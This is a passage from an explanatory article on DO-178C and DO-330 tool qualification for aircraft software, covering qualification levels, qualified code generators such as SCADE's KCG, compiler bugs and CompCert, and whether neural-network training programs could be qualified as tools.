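# Tool qualification under DO-330 and the training of neural networks

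## Certified software, its tools and trained networks

Tool qualification is how a developer of aircraft software shows that it can rely on a software tool for a stated use in a stated project, and so can skip some checks of the tool's output. Two documents govern it. DO-178C, the main standard for assuring the software that flies, lists objectives that a project has to meet. Its companion, DO-330, covers how to qualify the tools that help make or check that software. RTCA, an American standards organisation, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, wrote both together. They finished in 2011, before the boom in machine learning, and did not have it in mind.

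Neither document is law, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognises both in its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) as an acceptable way to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. A company may propose another way if it gives equivalent safety and the agency approves it. A company that uses DO-178C has to satisfy every objective for its software.

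### Software levels and the chain of checks

The number of objectives depends on the software level. A safety assessment, separate from the software work, sets the level according to the worst effect a malfunction could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to some on board | 69 | 18 |
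| C | Major: much smaller safety margin, heavier crew workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience, a changed flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

"With independence" means that the person who checks an item did not write it.

Most of the objectives concern a chain of documents that runs from what the aircraft needs down to the code. For example, the aircraft might need a display that shows the pilot a steady airspeed. Software engineers refine that need into a high-level requirement. George Romanski, head of Verocel, explains in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* that such a requirement expresses how the software should behave at its boundary with the rest of the system. Here it might be to show the average of the last eight readings. A low-level requirement then gives enough detail to write code from.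 It could say that the software starts a counter at 0 and, while the counter is less than 8, adds the reading with that number to a total and raises the counter by one, then divides the total by 8. A programmer turns this into source code, which a compiler turns into the executable code that the aircraft's computer runs.

Each stage of the software's development has its own checks. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, lists separate tables of objectives for verifying the requirements, the design and the code, for testing the executable, and for verifying the verification itself. For the airspeed display, one reviewer compares the high-level requirement with the system's needs, another compares the low-level requirement with the high-level one, and a third compares the source code with the low-level requirement. Testers run the executable against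 both sets of requirements. Someone then measures whether the tests covered every requirement and every statement of the code, because a statement that no test reaches may do something that no requirement calls for.

Engineers also record which code comes from which requirement, a practice called tracing. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), every line of code must trace to a requirement and every requirement to code. A missing link is a warning that the code serves no requirement or that nobody implemented the requirement.

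The checks overlap on purpose, so that tests can catch an error the code reviewer missed. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) calls these checks verification filters and names the use of several filters as one of the main principles of DO-178C.

DO-178C requires fewer checks at lower software levels. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructed the argument that the standard leaves implicit at each level. At Level D, the two main premises are that the high-level requirements properly refine the system's requirements and that the executable satisfies the high-level requirements. Low-level requirements and source code are checked only from Level C upwards. Level B adds stricter test coverage and more independent checking, and Level A adds more of both. Holloway and Graydon also looked for reasons why a given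 set of objectives should suffice, and in most cases found none in the standard or its supporting material. The committee behind DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed much less on why. This makes it awkward to replace a check with something new, since the standard often does not record what the check contributed.

### When a tool needs qualification

Software tools produce or check much of this chain, and a faulty tool can undo people's careful work. Suppose that a code generator, a program that translates a design model into source code by fixed rules, silently turns "less than" into "less than or equal". The airspeed routine, which should add eight readings, now runs its counter from 0 to 8 and also adds whatever number is next in memory. With eight readings of 250 knots, the total should be 2,000 and the average 250. If the extra memory cell holds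 zero, as it may well do on a test bench, the display is still right. If it holds 400 in flight, the display shows 300 knots, and the pilot believes the aircraft is flying 50 knots faster than it is. The generator repeats this error, which a programmer might make only once, in every loop it translates.

A reviewer who reads the generated source code against the low-level requirement has a good chance of seeing the wrong symbol. But companies buy code generators partly to avoid that reading, and the rule on qualification covers this case. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, the joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group, summarizes the rule. A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. It does not need qualification if it plays no part in meeting an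 objective or if someone verifies its output independently of the tool.

A compiler could make the same "less than" mistake, and its output goes straight into the aircraft, but the Forum lists compilers among the tools that typically need no qualification, because the project tests the compiled software anyway. The Forum's contrasting example is a generator that writes Level A source code from diagrams, which needs qualification at the most demanding of the five tool qualification levels when no one reviews the code against the diagrams. A tool's level depends on the software level and on three criteria for what the tool could do wrong.

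A developer who qualifies a tool does more work on the tool and less on each of its outputs. Holloway and Graydon quote DO-178C's condition that the tool must give confidence at least equivalent to that of the processes it replaces. The developer can instead leave the tool unqualified and verify all of its output.

### Weights, loss and the gradient update

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers, its weights. The program multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through simple fixed functions and repeats this over many layers. A training program, not an engineer, chooses the weights, using examples that each pair an input with the output the developers want.

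To do so, the training program needs a measure of how bad the current weights are. This is the loss, a single number computed from the gap between the network's outputs and the wanted ones. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w := w − (step size) × (gradient of the loss)

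The smallest possible network has one weight w and computes w × x from an input x. Suppose its only training example has input 2 and target output 6, the loss is the squared error (w × 2 − 6)², and w starts at 1. The network outputs 2, so the error is −4 and the loss is 16. The gradient is 2 × 2 × (−4) = −16. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The network now outputs 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. A second step raises w to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3, where the output is 6 and the loss is zero.

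Real training differs mainly in scale. A network may have millions of weights, and the program usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each of many thousands of steps. The result depends on the training recipe, which consists of the data, the network's architecture, the loss function, the settings (including step size), the random seed, the code and the hardware.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) considers only networks that learn during development and then fly with frozen weights. It excludes systems that keep learning in operation, which add more complexity. With a frozen network, the aircraft carries the inference model, which is the trained network converted to run on the target computer, but not the training program.

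The code of an inference model is short and simple, mostly multiplication and addition, and a programmer can write and trace it in the usual way. But it reveals very little about what the network does, because the same code may recognise runways with one set of weights and cats with another set of the same size. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier test in which one randomly picked input was enough to exercise all of a network's code, so a project could reach the coverage that DO-178C requires and learn almost nothing about the network's behaviour. They see tracing the weights as a bigger problem, because they consider it practically impossible to map the values of automatically tuned weights to particular functions. They find a way around this at Level D, where the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply, but the problem remains from Level C upwards.

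### Training as a code generator

So a program, not a person, produces the part of the product that determines its behaviour, much like a code generator. This suggests qualifying the training program and then checking the weights it produces less, or not at all. Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues (2023) proposed a version of this approach in *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development*, extending the criteria for tool qualification to the tools that manage training data and train models. The alternative is to treat training as an unqualified tool and verify every network in full.

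The choice also matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. If the process that makes a model cannot be trusted on its own, assurance has to come from examining the model.

Two properties are easy to confuse when judging what a qualified training program would be good for. The first is correct calculation, meaning that the weights are those the training recipe should produce. The second is intended function, meaning that the network does what the system requires in operation, including on inputs absent from the training data.

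The one-weight network shows that training can be calculated correctly and still produce the wrong function. Suppose the required behaviour is to add four to the input. The training example, which pairs an input of 2 with an output of 6, is then accurate. Training drives w to 3 without an arithmetical error, but the network turns an input of 5 into 15 where the system needs 9. One example is too few and the network is too simple for the job, yet a qualified training program would carry out this training faithfully.

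A faulty training program can also produce a network that meets its requirement. Suppose the network must triple its input, and a bug in the training program drops the factor of 2 from the gradient. The first step then gives 1.4 instead of 1.8. After fifty steps, both the faulty and correct versions have reached 3.000 to three decimal places, so the finished network behaves as required.

Conventional software has the same gap. Holloway and Graydon point out that software can satisfy its high-level requirements and still fail to perform its intended function if those requirements do not properly refine the system's requirements. DO-178C relies on an inference from correctness to safety, which holds only because a separate process is supposed to have made the system's requirements right. Pothon describes the same limit for a qualified code generator, whose qualification gives confidence that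 the code implements the model but no reason to believe the model is right. For a code generator this is tolerable, because engineers can read the design model, compare it with the requirements and simulate it before any code exists.

Training takes the recipe as its input, which is not quite an input of that kind. Nothing in the one-weight recipe stated what the output should be at 5. Guidance that EASA developed with the company Daedalean, in a project on a runway detector, treats the two properties separately. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* summarises the guidance as saying that learning should be repeatable and convergent, and that the inference model's performance needs to be verified separately. The run that ended at 3 was repeatable and convergent.

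The missing statement is also hard to supply for a real network. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) lists this among the obstacles to certification: a model's complete behaviour is difficult to capture when the training data are millions of images, which reduces confidence that the behaviour will always match the intent.

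## What the standard asks of a tool

Tool qualification also starts from written requirements, but for the tool rather than the aircraft's software. Before writing them, a company must use Section 12.2 of DO-178C to determine how much rigour the tool needs. DO-330 then sets out the objectives for each level of rigour. Pothon explains in the 2013 guide that the committee kept the criteria separate from the objectives so that other industries could use DO-330 with their own criteria.

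RTCA and EUROCAE sell the text of DO-330. Free accounts of it include Pothon's guide and short notes by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, which are educational and not official guidance. The FAA circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-330 as a method of tool qualification, as does EASA's nearly identical AMC 20-115D.

### Three criteria and five levels

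DO-178C sorts tools by what they could do wrong and by how much other checking a project drops because of them. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, sets out three criteria:

- **Criterion 1** covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software and which could therefore insert an error.
- **Criterion 2** covers a tool that automates a verification process, and so could fail to detect an error, when the project also uses its output to justify dropping or reducing something else. That may be a verification process other than the one the tool automates, or a development process that could affect the airborne software.
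- **Criterion 3** covers a tool that, within its intended use, could fail to detect an error, if criterion 2 does not apply.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015), a talk by an engineer at the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, shows the full table in its slides.

| Tool falls under | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
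|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is the most rigorous tool qualification level. Pothon's guide describes code generators, and similar tools that write configuration files or parameter data, as the main and perhaps only examples of criterion 1 tools. A training program would also meet criterion 1 if nobody verified the weights it writes.

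Only some faults in a criterion 1 tool endanger an aircraft, as Pothon explains in the 2015 paper. If the tool crashes, it normally produces no output, so there is no software. If its output is malformed code, the compiler rejects the code. If it writes a wrong comment or creates data that nothing uses, the software still meets its requirements. A fault is dangerous when the output does not comply with the tool's input and no later step detects the error. By that definition, if a training program correctly fits an inadequate set of examples, the result is not a tool error.

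### One analyser at two levels

Criteria 2 and 3 differ only in what a company claims for the tool. In the earlier airspeed routine, a faulty loop adds a ninth value from the next memory cell. The software is Level A, and the company has a static analyser (a program that examines source code without running it) that looks for reads beyond the end of a list.

At first the company uses the analyser only to replace the reviewer's search for such reads. It claims credit for part of one objective, that the source code is accurate and consistent. Testers still run the executable, and some of their tests check for the same fault, for instance by putting 400 in the neighbouring cell and seeing whether the display goes wrong. If the analyser misses the loop, those tests may catch it. This use falls under criterion 3, so the analyser needs TQL-5.

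Later the company argues that testers can stop looking for reads of this kind because the analyser has already ruled them out. The analyser is unchanged, but if it misses the loop now, there may be no later check to catch the error. The company is using the analyser to justify reducing a process that the analyser does not perform, so criterion 2 applies. The analyser needs TQL-4 for Level A software, but would stay at TQL-5 for Level C. In the terms of Pothon's guide, the company has removed one verification filter on the ground that the tool's own check is thorough enough to make the filter useless.

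TQL-4 is a large step up from TQL-5 for a company that bought its analyser, because it requires documents that only the tool's developer is likely to have. If the vendor will not provide them, the company can make the smaller claim that TQL-5 supports and keep the tests. Section 11 of DO-330 also lets the company add to the vendor's data until the objectives are met.

As an alternative, Pothon's 2015 paper suggests running two analysers that are unlikely to share an error, each at TQL-5. This is a personal view, which Pothon published independently after the Forum for Aeronautical Software discussed the proposed paper on such cases and could not easily agree. In its later note, *FTP1018 DO-330/ED-215 Section 11.5 Dissimilar Tools* (2017), the Forum holds that a second, dissimilar tool is no substitute for qualification but can change whether a tool needs it and at what level. Pothon argues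 that if neither tool has been qualified and nobody verifies their output, two tools earn no more credit than one, which is none. Even so, Pothon reports that some projects have had a pair of unqualified tools accepted for simple, systematic checks.

### The categories before DO-178C

Under DO-178B, the 1992 edition, which had only two categories of tool, the analyser would have been a "verification tool" in both uses. A development tool could insert an error and had to meet the same objectives as the software it helped to produce. A verification tool could only miss an error, and its user had to show that it met their requirements under normal operating conditions.

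DO-178C dropped the names "development tool" and "verification tool", according to the FAA's guide to the differences. Criterion 1 covers the former development tools, and Criteria 2 and 3 divide the former verification tools by the credit claimed. Cofer quotes the reason for this division, that confidence in one verification activity had been used to claim relief from objectives the activity was not meant to satisfy. The same slide carries the comment "WTF?", which suggests that not everyone found the new criterion obvious.

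The circulars from EASA and the FAA map old tool qualifications to the new levels. A development tool qualified for Level A software corresponds to TQL-1, one for Level B to TQL-2, and so on down to TQL-4 for Level D. The company may keep using its DO-178B processes for a development tool if the old qualification is high enough, and for a verification tool that now needs TQL-5. If a verification tool now needs TQL-4, the company must qualify it again under DO-330, even if neither the tool nor its use has changed. An example is an analyser once used to justify dropping tests on Level A software.

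The old categories are still in use. Both authorities let a company with established DO-178B processes apply those processes to new software, including for tool qualification. Among other conditions, the processes must have no known deficiencies, and the company must have used them before on a certified product at the same or a higher software level. A company that takes this route may not declare that the new software satisfies DO-178C.

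### The life cycle of a qualified tool

According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a tool at TQL-1 has to meet 76 objectives, five more than Level A software. The counts are close because the committee wrote DO-330 by adapting DO-178. One addition is a table of seven objectives for the tool's user, the team that applies the tool in a project. The tool's developer may be a different company or another group in the same company.

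The user's part begins with the tool operational requirements, which state what the tool must do in the project. The objectives include making these requirements complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent (Forum for Aeronautical Software, 2020). For a code generator, Pothon (2015) says the requirements must at least define the source code to generate for each permitted element of the design model, the order in which to assemble that code, the format of the output files, and the tool's status and error messages.

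For the airspeed display, one such requirement might define the exact loop that the generator must write for an averaging block, which starts its counter at 0 and repeats while the counter is less than 8. A generator that wrote "less than or equal" would break this requirement, and a tester could prove it. Pothon considers the completeness and accuracy of these requirements, especially the definitions of the code sequences, important to confidence in the generated code. No comparable list gives the right value of each weight for each element of a training set.

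The developer next refines the operational requirements into tool requirements. The user may leave functions that the project does not need out of the operational requirements, but the tool requirements must describe every function and feature of the tool. A feature that nobody asked for, such as an option to rearrange loops for speed, becomes a derived requirement, meaning one that does not trace to any higher-level requirement. The developer must show that the feature does not interfere with the functions and outputs the user asked for.

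A large tool may have many functions that a project never uses. DO-330 allows the company to qualify only some of them, or to qualify different functions at different levels, if a protection mechanism stops the less trusted functions from affecting the output of the others. The mechanisms Pothon lists are separation in memory and time, separation by function, and switching functions off. The developer has to describe the mechanism in the tool's architecture and verify that it works.

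Design and coding are much the same as for airborne software, with a review of each stage's output. The standard also has specific requirements for external components, because most tools use routines their developers didn't write to read files, allocate memory or display messages. The design must identify all such components and describe the interface to them. At TQL-1 and TQL-2, reviewers of the architecture check that the components are correctly identified and the interfaces are correct. At TQL-1, the tests must also exercise the interface and functionality of each external function the tool uses. This would require a lot of testing for a training program, which typically uses libraries for most of its arithmetic.

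DO-330 introduced these rules and dropped an earlier concern about object code, the machine instructions a compiler produces. Applying DO-178B to development tools for Level A software had raised the question of whether developers must trace the tool's own object code back to its source code. DO-330 gives no further guidance on object code.

The developer then tests the executable tool in a verification environment, which should be representative of the one where the user will run it. The developer derives test cases from the requirements and analyses whether they cover all the requirements and the structure of the code.

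Some tests must cover abnormal conditions and bad input. For these robustness tests, the tool requirements should list the ways the tool can fail and define its response to each. According to Pothon, the goal was to prevent wrong output. For example, a code generator that receives a damaged model file might have to stop with an error message and write no code, because a partial program could be mistaken for a complete one. A developer may instead define a general response without listing each failure, but must then add tests to complete the demonstration.

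After delivery, the user installs the tool and verifies it again, this time against the operational requirements. The Forum for Aeronautical Software quotes the objective that the installed tool's functionality and outputs must comply with those requirements. The user then has to validate both the requirements and the tool. DO-178C has no equivalent task and leaves the validation of software requirements to the system engineers. The user first reviews whether the operational requirements are complete and relevant enough for the credit claimed, then runs the tool to see whether it meets all the project's needs, including unwritten ones. Validation is the closest DO-330 comes to addressing intended function, but it concerns the function of the tool rather than that of the aircraft.

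In this sequence, a user writes requirements and a developer builds the tool to meet them. Commercial tools are seldom made this way, so Section 11.3 of DO-330 splits the operational requirements in two. The vendor writes its own version, builds the tool from it and verifies the tool against it. The user then adds project-specific information and restrictions, and validates the tool against the combined requirements.

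### What falls away at TQL-5

Most tools are TQL-5 and have to meet only 14 objectives, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software. The Forum describes the approach as a full black box, meaning that the user needs no evidence of how the tool was developed. TQL-5 leaves out the tool requirements, design, code reviews, developer's tests, coverage analysis and rules on external components.

The remaining tasks fall mostly to the user, who writes the operational requirements, installs the tool, checks that it meets those requirements and validates it for the credit claimed. There are also a few supporting tasks, such as identifying and archiving the version used. At every level, the user also has to analyse the tool's known problems. Pothon concedes that this may be hard without the vendor's data, but the committee insisted on it because a known limitation might reduce the credit a company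 can claim.

Even at TQL-5, a company has to address whether the tool is predictable. Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) lists what the certification plan should contain when a TQL-5 tool has no qualification plan of its own. The additional considerations include how to ensure that the tool is deterministic, which ordinarily means that the same input gives the same output. Training programs often lack this property unless someone takes steps to ensure it.

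Cofer told an audience of researchers that the requirements for checking tools are much less demanding than they imagined. The usual evidence at TQL-5 is a set of test cases showing that the tool meets its operational requirements, even if the tool produces mathematical proofs about software. The formal methods supplement to DO-178C requires the underlying method to be sound, meaning that it never gives a property as true when it may be false. Peer-reviewed papers typically provide the evidence for this. The supplement does not require a proof that the tool implements the method soundly.

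Lighter requirements for checking tools are reasonable because such a tool does harm only if the software already contains an error and both the tool and the remaining checks miss it. A criterion 1 tool can introduce an error itself, so DO-178C never assigns it TQL-5, even for Level D software. A company that wanted to qualify a training program would therefore need evidence of how the developer built the program, whatever the software level.

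### One system and one stated use

A tool is qualified for a particular project, so aviation has no list of permanently qualified tools. The Forum for Aeronautical Software quotes DO-178C's definition of tool qualification as a process for obtaining certification credit "within the context of a specific airborne system". The Forum warns against confusing this with the usage in IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems, where the term describes a level of quality that a tool has before anyone uses it.

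According to Pothon, a tool is qualified only for the system whose certification plan states the intention to use it, so companies that adopt an already qualified tool must do further qualification work, though they would like to avoid it. They can reduce this work by packaging the evidence that does not depend on the user separately from the evidence that does. Many vendors sell such packages, but the buyer still has to establish that the tool suits the environment in which it will run.

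A second project can reuse an unchanged tool if it needs the same TQL or a less demanding one, runs the same version, and keeps the same data, operational requirements and environments. If only the user's environment changes, such as with a new workstation, the user can handle the change without the developer by showing that the developer's test environment is still representative and reviewing the verification and validation done on site. If the tool itself changes, an impact analysis has to identify which verification to repeat.

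A tool's settings also matter. The FAA's guide to DO-178C notes that different code generator options may change the generated code, and that the company should analyse the effect. For a training program, the options would include the step size and the random seed.

A tool's good record in use can count towards its qualification to some extent. Following Pothon's example, the company could qualify the analyser at TQL-5, keep all the tests and record what happens. If the records show that some of those tests never found an error, the company may propose to drop them and qualify the analyser at TQL-4, with its service history replacing some of the missing evidence. The proposal would be stronger if the analyser had found errors in the same period, since tests also find nothing when programmers make no mistakes. Pothon thinks that service history may be easier to use for tools than for airborne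 software, but describes this route only for tools that check, not for tools that write part of the product.

A company may also ask for a lower TQL than the table gives. It must justify the request by how significant the credit is and how likely other activities are to detect the same errors, and it must coordinate closely with the authority. DO-178B had a similar provision, which Pothon calls difficult to apply in practice. The guide leaves open whether the new one will work better.

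The last rule covers tools used to develop or verify another tool. Suppose the developers of a TQL-1 code generator use a second program to write part of the generator's source code. An error in the second program could pass into the generator and from there into an aircraft. Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) quotes the rule from DO-330. If the second program could introduce an error into the generator and nobody verifies its output, it needs the same level as the generator, TQL-1. A tool that could only miss an error, such as a program that measures test coverage, needs TQL-5. Criterion 2 does not apply to tools used on other tools.

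In principle the chain could continue, since the second program was also made with tools. It stops wherever someone verifies a tool's output. It also stops at TQL-5, because a company that qualifies a tool at that level does not have to qualify the tools used to make it.

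## The record of code generators, compilers and checkers

Companies can justify relying on a program that writes part of an aircraft's software by qualifying the program, by leaving it unqualified and checking what it writes, or by proving mathematically that it translates correctly.

### SCADE and its code generator

KCG is a long-serving qualified code generator. It is part of SCADE, a commercial environment in which engineers design control software as diagrams, and it generates source code from SCADE models, mainly in C or Ada. According to *Scade 6*, by Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet, SCADE originated in the mid-1990s with support from Airbus and the electrical company Merlin Gerin, and the first version of KCG dates from 1999.

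A SCADE model is a set of equations between streams, which are sequences with one value for each cycle of the program. One of the paper's examples averages each input with the one before it:

average = x -> (x + pre x) / 2.0

Here "pre x" is the value of x in the previous cycle, and the arrow supplies the first value, when there is no previous cycle. If x is an airspeed that reads 250, 254 and then 252 knots, the averages are 250, 252 and 253. The language definition determines these averages, so the C code that KCG generates must produce them, even though the form of the code can vary with KCG's options.

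Before it writes code, KCG checks that the model's data types match, that values used together are present in the same cycle, that no value depends on itself within a cycle, and that no output depends on an undefined initial value. If any check fails, KCG stops. Otherwise it rewrites constructs such as state machines into a small core language, then translates the result into step-by-step instructions and outputs them as source code.

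The KCG specification sets out the language's static rules and the rewriting steps in formal notation. One team wrote the program from this specification, and an independent team tested it against the same specification. Colaço and colleagues report that the program has about 50,000 lines, the static rules alone take up about a hundred pages, and the detailed design is more than a thousand pages long.

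Ansys, SCADE's vendor, developed KCG as a TQL-1 tool for use on Level A software and describes its use in *Efficient Development of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2023). Ansys also lists qualification evidence for railway, automotive and general industrial standards on a product page.

Many aircraft carry code from such generators. *Esterel Technologies Expands Certification Coverage with SCADE*, a company announcement in Electronic Specifier from about 2008, reports that the European, Canadian and American authorities had qualified KCG for more than 25 aircraft programmes. By 2017, Colaço and colleagues counted about a hundred Level A avionics systems with such code. *Model Checking Flight Control Systems*, by Bochot, Virelizier and colleagues, reports that Airbus engineers design the most critical systems, including flight control, in SCADE, and that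 a qualified generator writes most of the embedded code.

Some companies write their own generators. Thales built one that turns XML files into source code for a Level B avionics system and qualified it at TQL-2 (Aviation Today, *Thales Develops, Verifies Autocode Generator Using AdaCore Tool*, 2017). All these accounts come from companies with an interest in the tools. They are good evidence that authorities accept qualified generators, but they count projects and give no error rate.

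### The credit for a qualified generator

An appendix to DO-330 answers frequently asked questions (FAQs). FAQ D.8 covers what a company can claim for a qualified code generator. Pothon reports that the committee approved this FAQ only after a long and difficult discussion. Like the other FAQs, it explains the guidance and adds no new rules.

The first credit a company can claim covers six source code objectives that reviewers would otherwise have to satisfy by reading the code. For example, the code must comply with the low-level requirements, trace to them, and be accurate and consistent. The claim holds if the tool requirements define every translation rule, reviewers have verified the rules, and tests show that the generator implements them.

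Each project team still has to confirm that the generator processed all the input files, since a skipped file would leave some requirements without code. The team also has to analyse running time and stack memory once the code exists. Ansys also lists checks for numeric overflow on the target computer, for the interfaces to any handwritten code, and for errors in the generator's log, which must contain none.

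DO-178C also requires tests of the executable against the low-level requirements, which in this case are the model. FAQ D.8 offers three scenarios for these tests. In the first, testers write tests from the model. For the averaging equation, they could feed in 250 and 254 and expect 252. In the second, they write tests from the requirement behind the model, that the display should show a steady airspeed, and use those to cover the model's details too. In the third, the company relies on the generator's qualification and on tests of a representative set of models, which it runs once, during qualification, rather than repeating them for each new version of the airborne software.

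The third scenario could save a lot of work, but the company has to show that its one-time tests are equivalent to the tests the project would have run. It does this by sorting possible models into equivalence classes, groups that the generator treats alike, so that one model can represent its group. This approach is plausible for a program that works by fixed rules. If KCG always translates "pre" in the same way, a test of "pre" in one model is evidence about other models that contain it.

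KCG generates only source code, so the compiler can still introduce errors. Ansys sells a kit for this problem and relates it to the third scenario. The kit contains sample C code with every elementary construct that KCG can generate and many combinations of them. The user compiles the sample with the project's own compiler and options, runs it on the target computer and compares the outputs with reference values. The user also has to check that the project's code is no more complex than the sample, for instance in how deeply it nests expressions, because the sample doesn't represent more complex code.

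For the model's logic, Ansys recommends something close to the second scenario. Engineers write test cases from the high-level requirements and run them on the model in simulation, then again on the target computer. A separate tool measures how much of the model the tests exercise. Ansys argues that, under stated conditions, full coverage of the model implies full coverage of the code KCG generates from it, so the project can skip measuring coverage of the code. The measuring tool then falls under criterion 2 and needs TQL-4 for Level A software.

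None of this credit extends to the model, and Pothon adds that a company should not use a code generator to verify one.

Even a perfect code generator copies design faults into the code, so qualifying the generator does not remove them. Bochot and colleagues report such a fault in an early SCADE design for the ground spoilers of the Airbus A380, which are wing panels that reduce lift after landing and must not extend in flight. The design broke this rule when a component that remembers a past event failed to reset after a particular combination of pilot actions and an unusual flight path. Tests of the model missed the fault because they did not include such flight paths, and laboratory tests found it later.

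The researchers then applied a model checker, a program that searches a design's possible behaviours for a violation of a stated property. It found the known failure and a second one with a different flight path. For the corrected design, the checker took about 48 hours to establish that the spoilers could not extend in flight, assuming no sensor faults and no computer resets. Engineers could run this search because the SCADE model is an exact description of what the software will do, and they could write the safety rule separately from it.

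### Ordinary compilers and their errors

Most companies leave their compilers unqualified and test the compiled software. A large study of compiler errors, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), supports this caution. The researchers built Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. A test script compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums they print, which are numbers computed from the program's variables at the end of the run. If one compiler's version prints a different checksum from the others, that compiler is probably wrong.

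This method works only if each program has a single correct output. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, to which it assigns no meaning, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, for which a compiler may choose among several results. Two correct compilers could therefore disagree about a program containing either. Much of Csmith's code is there to avoid generating such programs. The researchers did not know the right checksum for any program, but they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong one.

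Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 202 were in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used free compilers, and GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. Every compiler in the study, including several that companies routinely use for safety-critical embedded systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC miscompiled a comparison of 1 with 255, so the compiled program treated 1 as larger.

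Wrong code is more dangerous than a compiler crash, because a crash produces no software to install on an aircraft. Developers of Level A software commonly turn off optimisation, which rearranges code for speed, but this does not remove the danger. Yang and colleagues found 23 bugs that appeared even without optimisation, and 11 of them produced wrong code.

In another experiment, the researchers compiled a million random programs with successive releases of both compilers. One LLVM release miscompiled about 7.5% of them, while the newest miscompiled 0.0002%, after LLVM's developers had fixed many of the bugs that the study reported. A good record for one release is thus weak evidence about the next, which fits DO-330's rule that a user can reuse a qualification only for the same version.

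These rates do not carry over to aircraft. Csmith is designed to generate unusual programs, whereas avionics code usually keeps to a restricted part of C. However, Yang and colleagues warn that automatically generated code can exercise compiler paths that developers test less well, and code from SCADE models is automatically generated.

MTU, a German company that builds diesel engines for emergency generators in nuclear power plants, long used an ordinary commercial compiler with a good record. New bugs still turned up now and then, according to MTU's account in the paper *CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018). Engineers had to evaluate each bug and sometimes change the code and their review checklists. When the supplier stopped supporting that version, MTU could pay either to find out whether newly discovered bugs affected the old version or to qualify a newer one.

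### A second tool as the checker

A company can also have a separate program check each output of an unqualified tool. In translation validation, the checker compares a translator's input with its output after every run and reports any difference in meaning. Code inspection applies the same idea to a design model and the source code generated from it. The checker needs no information about how the translator works, and each result applies only to the output it checked.

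One such checker is Valex, which covers the last steps between source code and executable. A compiler often produces assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions, which the assembler and linker then turn into the executable. According to AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation*, Valex compares the instructions in the assembly code with those in the executable. It also checks that names refer to the same things throughout, and that variables have the right sizes and starting values and are in the right parts of the file.

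The attraction lies in the level of qualification. For Level A software, the checker needs TQL-5 or TQL-4, whereas the generator would need TQL-1.

FAQ D.7 covers using a qualified tool to verify an unqualified one. According to Pothon, the main concern was whether the qualified tool can satisfy all the objectives that apply to the output. For example, an inspector that confirms every calculation in the airspeed routine matches its model has checked that the code complies with the low-level requirements. If it doesn't check coding standards, a reviewer or another tool still has to. The company must also consider the inspector's settings, since with the wrong options it may pass code it should reject.

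The next condition is that no single error may affect both tools. If one team writes both and believes that the averaging block covers nine readings when the language definition specifies eight, the generator writes a faulty loop and the inspector approves it. The same can happen if both tools read the model file with a shared library that drops part of the diagram. FAQ D.7 suggests separate teams, separate development processes or different technical approaches, and it discusses shared components such as libraries.

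Airbus encountered a milder form of this problem. Bochot and colleagues used a model checker to check the design against 135 detailed requirements for the A400M transport aircraft. They found no more errors than ordinary model tests did and spent two to three times as long. They suspect that the requirements were too similar to the design, and observe that a property detects fewer errors the more closely its wording resembles the model's.

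The last condition, protection, is that the unqualified tool must not interfere with the qualified one. For example, a generator that overwrites the inspector's copy of the model could make a wrong program appear to match. If the objective requires independence, DO-330 specifies stronger separation.

### CompCert, a compiler with a proof

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that it translates correctly. Coq, a proof assistant program, checked the proof. The theorem covers a program's observable behaviour, meaning whether it stops or runs forever and the sequence of inputs and outputs it exchanges with the outside world. If CompCert produces compiled code without reporting an error, any observable behaviour of that code is one that the definition of C allows for the source program, except that the compiled code may replace undefined behaviour with something else.

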